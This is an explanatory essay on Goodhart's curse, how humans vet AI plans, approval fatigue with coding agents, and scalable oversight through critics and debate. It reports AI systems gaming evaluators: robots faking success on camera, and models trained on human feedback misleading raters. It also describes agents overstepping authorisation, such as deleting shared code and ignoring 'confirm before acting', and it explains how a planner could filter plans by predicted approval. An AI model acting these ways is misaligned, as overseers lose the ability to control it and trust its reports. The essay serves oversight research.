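This comes to about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and only 4.9 for a million, so the curse grows slowly when errors are normally distributed.

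The search was useless in this example because no plan was better than any other. Real plans differ in value, and the more they differ, the less the errors matter. Smith and Winkler (2007) give corrected figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With gaps of one standard deviation, the top-rated option is the best one 73% of the time, and its true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54, not the 0.22 they first printed. With gaps of three standard deviations, it is the best one 98% of the time, and the average shortfall is only 0.07.

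Suppose the plans' true values also follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independent of the errors. Then, on average, half of any high rating reflects the plan's true value and the other half is error.

| Plans compared | Average rating of the top plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

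A plan picked at random would have an average true value of 0, so choosing by rating is a large improvement, and a longer search improves the chosen plan further. The top-rated plan still probably isn't the best of the thousand, because whatever ranks first on one measure rarely ranks first on another, even when the two are closely related (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*).

If the manager treats the rating as the plan's true value, they may approve a plan that isn't worth carrying out. Suppose each of these plans would cost the equivalent of 3 units to carry out. The top plan looks worthwhile at its rating of 4.6, but its true value of 2.3 is less than the cost.

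Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each rating toward what the manager would have expected before she read the plan. If true values average 0 with a standard deviation of s, and her errors have a standard deviation of e, she should multiply the rating by

s² / (s² + e²)

In the table this means halving every rating, which leaves the plans in the same order. The order can change if she judges some kinds of plan less reliably than others. If s is 1, a familiar plan rated 1.5 with an error spread of 0.5 is worth an estimated 1.2, while an unfamiliar plan rated 3 with an error spread of 2 is worth an estimated 0.6.

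Without this correction, a search favours plans that are hard to judge. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes someone estimating the value of ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and her estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and her estimates of them have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, one of the losing actions will get the highest estimate.

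The correction works only if the manager knows how unreliable her ratings are. Arbital warns that a search over enough plans will find ones whose ratings are less reliable than she thinks. This is likely to happen with a plan that has an unanticipated consequence, because the plan may look entirely familiar and so get only a small correction.

### Errors with heavy tails

The table also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors are heavy-tailed instead, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Under a normal distribution, that probability falls much faster.

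Suppose one plan in 1,000 is rated more than 10 units too high, and one in 100,000 is rated more than 100 units too high. True values still follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one plan in 10²³ is really worth 10 or more. If the AI finds a plan rated above 10, the rating almost certainly comes from a large error, and the plan is probably ordinary.

Kwa and colleagues proved a general version. If the error in the ratings is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, demanding ever higher ratings eventually brings the average true value of the selected plans back to that of a plan picked at random. If the error has a light enough tail, and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the average true value keeps rising.

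The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high total. With normal distributions, a moderately high value plus a moderately high error is much more common than an extreme amount of either. With a heavy-tailed error, one extreme error is more common than any such combination. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same work, shows that the average true value can rise under mild selection, then fall back as selection gets stronger. A manager might therefore do better with the top-rated of ten plans than with the top-rated of a million.

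Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs trained to predict people's ratings. The models' ratings were mostly close to normally distributed, which suggests that their errors have light tails too. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, although the researchers couldn't search every possible text for extreme ratings.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In one counterexample, a reviewer rates very good and very bad plans perfectly and makes errors only on ordinary ones. The highest ratings then go to ordinary plans, because those are the only ones she can overrate.

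A commenter on the post raised a similar objection about expert review. An expert's opinion of a proposal is usually sound, the commenter argued, but if the proposal contains extremely clever manipulation, that opinion no longer reflects its quality at all. The commenter didn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise. Answering a different objection, one of the post's authors wrote that they had deliberately studied independent errors, and that cases where pursuing one goal damages another were probably more important overall.

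Unanticipated consequences violate the assumption. Suppose the manager rates plans from 0 to 10 and gives an 8 to one that will kill a hundred patients. Her error is very large because the plan is so harmful. If errors like this are common among the top-rated plans, choosing by rating can leave her worse off than choosing at random, which can't happen in Kwa and colleagues' model.

### Goodhart's curse

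The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Arbital's example is IBM, which once paid programmers per line of code. Paying this way weakens any connection between lines of code and useful work.

Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. A powerful AI that maximizes a stand-in U for people's true values V will tend to find outcomes where U is higher than V. This happens even when the AI isn't looking for loopholes, because very high values of U are more likely where U overestimates V. A more powerful AI searches more possibilities, so it can find smaller flaws in U.

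Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. It credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with the main counterexample, the case in the table above. When value and error are both normally distributed, picking the highest rating is still the best available strategy.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways selection can weaken the link between a measure and a goal, each called a Goodhart effect.

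| Variant | What weakens the link | Example from plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High ratings come partly from lucky errors | The top-rated of 100 similar staff rotas is only slightly better than the rest |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds | A manager who is good at judging small changes rates a plan to merge forty hospitals |
| Causal | An action raises the measure without raising the goal | Careful planners write long risk sections, so an AI adds a long risk section to every plan |
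| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | A consultant paid by a glove supplier puts its gloves in the plans the manager is likely to overrate |

Regressional effects occur with any imperfect measure, but on their own they mostly cause disappointment. Extremal effects are more dangerous for vetting. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an instrument that measures wind speed accurately up to its design limit and reads too low above it. A reviewer's judgment may have a similar limit, and her earlier successes would not show her where it is.

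Adversarial effects can be hard to detect even in a full record of the plans. The consultant could put the supplier's gloves in half of his plans, so that an audit of them all would find no favouritism. But if the manager overrates the plans in that half, most of the plans she approves will include the gloves. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this case mathematically, as a correlation that is zero across all the options but positive among those selected.

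According to Arbital, designers would want to fix this by having the AI treat approval as evidence of what people want, instead of as the goal, but they would still have to define "what people want". The AI would then search for outcomes where that definition is wrong. In Arbital's example, an AI is at first unsure what people want and pays attention when they object. After studying human brains, it concludes that giving everyone heroin best satisfies its definition. Because it is no longer uncertain, it stops treating a shout of "stop!" as evidence.

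### Refusals also select plans

A refusal stops one plan, but the AI can submit another. Suppose every plan it can find is harmful, and the manager has a 1% chance of approving each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n plans gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that she approves at least one harmful plan is about 10% after ten submissions and 63% after a hundred. To keep that chance below 5% over a hundred submissions, she could wrongly approve no more than about one in 2,000 harmful plans. The overall danger also depends on how many acceptable plans exist for the AI to find.

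Real submissions aren't independent. If the manager refuses a plan because patients couldn't reach the clinic by bus, she will probably check the buses next time, so minor variations on the plan should get through less often than the formula predicts. But the AI may also learn from the refusals. If her chance of a false approval starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each refusal, a harmful plan will probably get through by the twelfth submission. If her chance stayed at 1%, the probability of that would be 11%.

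An AI that can predict an operator's verdicts can discard the plans she would refuse before she sees any. She might then review a single plan and like it, without knowing that it was the first of 500 that she was likely to approve. It would help her to know how many plans the AI considered and whether it used her likely verdict to choose among them.

After refusing several plans, a manager may do better to change the task than to ask for another plan. If the AI keeps proposing ways to drive patients away from the clinic, the problem is probably that the manager asked for a shorter wait without saying that the clinic must treat the same number of patients. Adding that requirement removes the reason for all such plans, rather than ruling them out one at a time.

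### Looking successful

Simple robots have learned to look successful without succeeding. In the work on learning from human preferences that produced the simulated backflip, OpenAI also reported that a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that people watching thought it was holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

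A commenter on Arbital passed on a similar story from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. Her team demonstrated a task, which the commenter thought was putting a block into a slot, and trained the robot to recognise success. The robot then placed the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far away. The team apparently fixed this by also giving the robot its joint positions. The account is second-hand, and a trained recogniser rather than a person judged success, but it shows that a robot can learn to make a failed task look successful without anyone designing it to deceive.

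Both repairs depended on somebody noticing that the object was in the wrong place, which is easy in a laboratory. Someone reviewing a plan has only the forecast and can't check it against the actual result.

When an AI optimises a report, the reader's reaction can become part of its plan, as in the example of the AI that got rid of a patient's disease by giving him a hopeless prognosis that drove him to suicide. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* uses the case to show why changing the target doesn't easily solve the problem. If designers reward accurate explanations, a true or self-fulfilling report can still do harm. If they reward good results regardless of accuracy, the AI may tell people something false because acting on it leads to a result the AI counts as good. If they reward the reader's happiness, the AI has a reason to persuade people to take drugs.

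In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky extends this argument to an AI that follows instructions. By default, the AI would predict more success in futures where its users give it easier instructions, so it could influence them as a way to achieve its task. The same reasoning applies to approval, since an easily satisfied reviewer makes success more likely. The argument only covers what an AI would do if nobody had designed it otherwise, so it doesn't show that such influence is unavoidable.

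Training language models on human judgments raises the same concern. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that people made more errors evaluating a model's answers after the model had been trained on human feedback. Researchers who later examined the code reported serious faults in the training setup, so the size of the effect deserves little weight. The online shop experiment by Liang and colleagues also supports the concern, since shoppers rated the chatbot that misled them as highly as the better one until they learned the outcome.

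Reward models provide further evidence. In a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Kwa and colleagues cite, optimising answers harder against a small reward model eventually lowered their true quality. Because reward models appear to have light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors and true quality are linked. Training that pushes a model toward answers with large reward-model errors may also push it toward features people would dislike if they recognised them.

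### Choosing at random among good plans

One response to Goodhart's curse is to search less hard for the highest-rated plan. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an AI called a quantilizer, which draws on a source of usually harmless plans, such as those a competent hospital planner might write. It ranks the plans by rating and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

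If q is 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to choose a given plan as the planner was to propose it. If one in a million of the planner's proposals contains a hidden disaster, the quantilizer will choose such a proposal at most once in 10,000 tries, however highly the manager would rate it. An AI that picked the top-rated of a million proposals might choose a disastrous one most of the time.

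Choosing a plan at random from the top 1%, instead of taking the highest-rated one, can sacrifice little value. With value and error spread equally, as in the table, the random choice has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the highest-rated of 1,000 plans. That loss of 0.4 standard deviations seems worth accepting for a manager who fears rare but very large errors.

The protection disappears if harmful plans are common among the planner's proposals. If 2% of the proposals are harmful in a way that wins high ratings, those plans could fill the entire top 1%. The limit also weakens if the AI makes several choices in a row. Three choices, each from the top 1%, could make a particular sequence up to a million times as likely as it would be without selection.

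Developers already use a looser limit when they train chatbots. They penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the ratings have a heavy tail. A model could get a very high average rating and a tiny penalty by behaving like the original almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous rating. A quantilizer avoids this because it limits how much more likely each individual answer can become.

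A researcher who co-wrote *When is Goodhart catastrophic* reports that Cassidy Laidlaw proved in 2025 that a stricter penalty limits the gap between measured and true reward, provided the two are initially correlated. The researcher still considered this restrictive, because a system that must stay close to its starting behaviour will probably be useful only if that behaviour is already capable. Quantilizers have the same drawback, because an AI that draws its plans from a planner who would never have thought of having doctors wash their hands is unlikely to discover the practice.

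Arbital calls the general aim mild optimization, meaning that the AI does a task reasonably well and then stops. This aim is harder to specify than it sounds. An AI that accepts any plan that scores above some threshold might accept a plan to turn itself into an unlimited optimizer, since that plan would also meet the threshold.

### Approving each step on its foreseen merit

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An AI trained in the ordinary way learns from what eventually happens, so it can learn early steps that are rewarded only because they make a later check easier to pass. Under MONA, the reward for each step depends on its immediate result and on an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be later, not on what actually follows.

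Suppose an AI writes the criteria for judging a hospital plan, then writes the plan. It can write strict criteria or vague ones that almost any plan would meet.

| Criteria | Manager's rating of the criteria | Later rating of the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Vague | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Ordinary training on the total teaches the AI to write vague criteria. Under MONA, the first step earns 7 for strict criteria and 4 for vague ones, so the AI learns to write strict criteria. The manager only has to prefer the strict criteria when she sees them, without working out how vague ones would help the AI later.

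This is a good way to prevent tricks that need several steps, but it doesn't correct errors within a single step. Training would still favour any criteria she overrated, so if the vague criteria looked rigorous and she rated them 8, the AI would learn to write them. The separation also weakens if she looks at how earlier plans scored and starts giving higher ratings to criteria that led to high scores, because later results then affect the reward through her ratings.

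MONA also limits what the AI can discover. The grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's games would probably have rated its odd bishop move poorly, since he didn't foresee the sacrifice it made possible. An AI that learned only from his foresight would have little reason to play it. For a hospital, losing some brilliant but baffling steps may be acceptable, particularly if a mistake would be hard to reverse. The DeepMind researchers tested MONA in small artificial environments, which are much less demanding than running a hospital.

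### Agents that don't seek high evaluations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2022, arguing that designers shouldn't build an agent whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. Such an agent has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes, so the evaluator has to rate every plan the agent could find sensibly. Making the evaluator a little better doesn't remove the agent's reason to look for mistakes.

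Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the result itself and uses evaluations to help achieve it. Suppose one AI wants patients to recover and another wants a high rating from the manager. Both think of a plan that would look excellent to the manager but leave patients untreated. The plan would give the second AI what it wants, but the first would reject it because patients wouldn't recover. The first AI can also have imperfect judgment without trying to exploit the flaws, much as a parent who wants her child to be healthy doesn't look for ways to fool herself about the child's health.

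This argument is persuasive about which agent would be safer, but it doesn't explain how to build that agent. If developers reward an AI for plans that people rate highly, they may get either agent, since both can earn high ratings during training. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a commenter objected to assuming that training on feedback has the same effect as selecting highly rated outputs. A co-author replied that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose and then fell at the same relative rate under both, so he would treat them as equivalent until someone showed how to make training do better. Those experiments involved fairly small models answering questions, so they don't settle what goals a more capable planner would develop.

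An agent of Turner's kind would still need vetting if its goal left something out. An AI whose only goal was shorter waits might propose moving the clinic away from the bus route. The manager would have a good chance of catching this, because the AI wouldn't have chosen the plan based on whether she would approve it.

Vetting as Karnofsky described it already has some of this advantage, because his tool's score doesn't include the operator's approval. The advantage fades once developers train the AI on her approvals and refusals. To preserve it, the manager could use her refusals to reword requests but not to train the AI. The AI would then repeat some bad suggestions, and she would spend time refusing them. Developers could compromise by training the AI on some reviewers' decisions and leaving the final decision to other reviewers whose decisions were never used to train it, although this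 would help less if all the reviewers tended to miss the same things.

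## How people approve the plans of present-day AI agents

A manager who wrongly approves only 1% of harmful plans is already at risk from an AI that selects plans for her approval. People who supervise today's AI agents missed far more than 1% in the experiments that have tested them. An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files or use websites on someone's behalf, and its users approve or refuse its work every day.

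### Plans, permission prompts and automatic approval

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result.

Some agents write a plan and wait for the user to accept, edit or reject it before they start. Many also stop for permission before individual actions. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user to approve every file write and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

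Automatic approval with exceptions removes most of these interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent freely read files and edit those in its own project. A second model checks riskier actions and blocks any that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that individual subscribers and teams would get this mode by default from August, while large companies still had to turn it on.

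### Checking a plan before the work starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people were given six everyday tasks and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model. For each task, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had faults. One group could edit the plans, another could correct the agent at each step, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All the participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

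He et al. counted trust as well placed if a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. The ranges in the table cover the four groups.

| Task | Agent's plan | People whose trust was well placed | Correct results without human involvement | Correct results when people edited the plan and checked each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
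| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

People usually trusted the plans, and they trusted flawed ones about as often as sound ones. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could perform only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but only 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions.

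Editing also made good plans worse. The alarm plan started with the top rating of 5, but its average rating fell to 4.3 in one of the two groups that could edit it and to 4.8 in the other. Across all six tasks, results were correct 56% of the time with full human involvement and 54% with none.

These faults were mistakes in doing the task, not harmful side effects, and trusting a flawed plan didn't always lead to failure. The credit card plan, for example, worked 78% of the time without help. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people can't tell good plans from bad ones by reading them than about how much harm they would let through. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because they "looked fine".

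### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a danger.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 3% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To tell careful approval from habit, someone has to plant a request that deserves refusal and check whether reviewers approve it.

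Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The model that allows or blocks commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused just six that the model allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

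Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own files, so they probably looked less carefully than people with something to lose would. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference auto mode caused.

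Reviewers did better in an experiment with everyday tasks, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and let through 40% of the seven excessive ones. Their approval rate was 88% for phoning the airport, 35% for permanently deleting an old timesheet, and 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling.

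Some participants may have been glad to have the assistant call the airport, so their approvals may not have been false. Participants were more careful about actions with more obvious consequences. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including any recipient or amount of money. That may partly explain why they refused more often than Anthropic's testers, who had to recognise the danger in a command, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

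People who read a command before approving it may still not see what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a routine-looking instruction to run a script but not what the script would do.

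Asking people for approval less often didn't make them more careful in Yan's experiment. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for participants to review, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the assistant asked. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions it asked about. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so operators' sense of control is a poor measure of how much they have.

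### The Valley of Dangerous Complacency

Arbital uses the term "Valley of Dangerous Complacency" for a situation in which an AI is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and its user is no longer alert to those errors when checking. The danger lies between an AI unreliable enough to keep its user watchful and a perfect one that doesn't need watching. The user might skip the check because the AI is right 99% of the time, when skipping it would be safe only at 99.999999%. At 100 requests a day, that is the difference between about one failure a day and one in about 2,700 years.

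If a fraction p of an agent's requests are harmful and its user misses a fraction m of those, the share of requests that cause harm is

p × m

Suppose one in 100 of an agent's requests is harmful and the user misses 10% of the harmful ones. One request in 1,000 then causes harm. If a new version makes harmful requests a tenth as often, or one in 1,000, but the user now misses 95% of them, 0.95 requests in 1,000 still cause harm, so the user is hardly any safer.

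In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The decline explains only a small part of the failures, because testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. They may have learned to click through prompts long before the experiment, or may not have recognised the commands as dangerous.

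Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. An older worry, from Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", is that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in.

People can also review an agent's work and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. An unanticipated consequence of a plan resembles a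 silent defect, because nothing prompts the reviewer to look for it.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues also heard accounts much closer to Arbital's valley. One person described becoming "mindless" once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another had started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. An obvious small mistake can therefore make users more careful, although it isn't clear how long this lasts.

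A better display may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent that operates a computer. A new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions weren't meaningfully more accurate. Operators who become more confident without becoming more accurate could be more likely to approve something they should reject.

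Experience changes both how people supervise agents and how much attention they pay. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. jc-aiwiki's third-party summary of the same Anthropic study says that fully automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Watching and interrupting may be a sensible use of attention when mistakes are easy to undo, but it doesn't help if the first sign of trouble is an irreversible action.

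### More work than reviewers can read

Reviewers may also stop looking closely because they have too much to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. The researchers measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes join the main program.

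The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but it seems unlikely that those with twice the work read everything as carefully as before.

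The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and soon after AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden decline, but these measures miss many defects and problems with long-term maintenance. A company can also usually reverse a bad software change, whereas a hospital that approves twice as many reorganisations with the same managers can't count on being able to reverse the bad ones.

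### What the plan leaves out

Even a sound plan leaves the agent some choices. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 717 of the tasks participants worked through had a top-rated plan, but 235 of those, about a third, ended in a wrong result. About half of these failures came from wrong details, and most of the rest happened because the agent didn't produce a valid action. For example, the Japan plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Newer agents make fewer such mistakes, but they also work longer between checks.

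An agent may also do more than the user authorised. Anthropic keeps a log of such cases from its own staff's work. One person asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code), and the agent deleted copies on a shared server. Another asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic attributes these cases to excessive initiative. In a later case, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website, and auto mode stopped it.

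Telling an agent to ask first may not be enough. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. An instruction in the conversation works only if the agent follows it, while a permission system outside the agent can block the action even if the agent ignores the instruction.

A person who approves a plan approves only the actions it describes. Suppose a hospital manager approves a plan to merge duplicate patient records, and two of the records conflict about an allergy. The agent might resolve this by deleting the older entry, even though nobody asked the manager about deleting medical information.

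Auto mode's second model also sometimes fails to make this distinction. In Anthropic's tests, it allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

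Operators could require separate approval for any action the plan doesn't mention. That would cover the allergy entry, but the agent would send many more prompts, and people would probably start approving them out of habit. Rules that forbid an action avoid this problem. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without anyone having to pay attention at the time. But people can write such rules only for consequences they have thought of.

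People who approve actions one at a time can also miss a harm that comes from combining them, as in the hospital plan that left the night cardiologist unreachable. *SEAM* (2026) studies computer-using agents on such tasks, where the harm becomes clear only when someone connects information from different screens.

The agents in the same study often carried out harmful tasks even when the underlying model could recognise the problem. The researchers showed each model what the agent would see and asked whether to proceed. Depending on the model and its settings, the agent still carried out between 16% and 68% of the harmful tasks for which the model's answer had been to stop. An agent that can assess a plan correctly may therefore still fail to act on that assessment.

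### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or triage emergency patients, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Most coding assistants would probably fall outside this requirement.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article explicitly names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such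 as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of harmful proposals that an overseer must catch. A hospital could give its staff a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and they might still approve nearly everything. The hospital could check by occasionally planting harmful proposals among the real ones, with a safeguard to keep them from being carried out, and counting how many its reviewers refuse.

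## Using other AI systems to find what the reviewer missed

A hospital that planted harmful proposals among the real ones might find that its reviewers approved most of them. It could then have a second AI search each plan for harm and show the reviewers what it found. If that AI finds that nobody can page the night cardiologist during a software update, a reviewer only has to recognise that this is unacceptable, which is much easier than discovering the problem herself. Researchers call methods like this, which help people judge AI work they couldn't judge well alone, scalable oversight.

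Using a separate AI as the critic also avoids a conflict of interest. A planner that is rewarded when its plan is approved has an incentive not to reveal the plan's faults, but a separate critic can be rewarded for finding them.

### Critics that list flaws

In the simplest method, a critic reads the plan and the information behind it, then lists specific objections. The reviewer checks each one and discards any that are wrong or trivial. If a serious objection remains, she rejects the plan or sends it back.

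*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people listed every flaw they could find in summaries of long texts. In half the cases, they also saw eight critiques from a language model. Some summaries were written by people who deliberately hid a flaw and told the researchers what it was. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. Their objections were only slightly less likely to be valid with this help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided objections valid and 71% of the aided ones.

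Even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The critic may also have detected flaws it didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. An operator could therefore ask a critic for an overall verdict as well as a list of flaws, and look more closely whenever the verdict is bad, even if the list is empty.

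OpenAI later trained AI critics to review computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and that the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

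More recent evidence suggests that a critic helps only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct, based on either the solver's argument alone or the solver's argument and a critic's opinion. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

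In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did much less checking once a critic took part. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense for a hospital too. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a manager might get most of the benefit by carefully checking one written critique.

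### Two AI systems arguing before a person

A planner may answer an objection convincingly, and the reviewer may not know whether to believe the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or proposed action, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

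A debate between two AIs can reduce a large dispute to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a big change to a program and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can then settle the argument by checking a version number, without reading the rest of the program.

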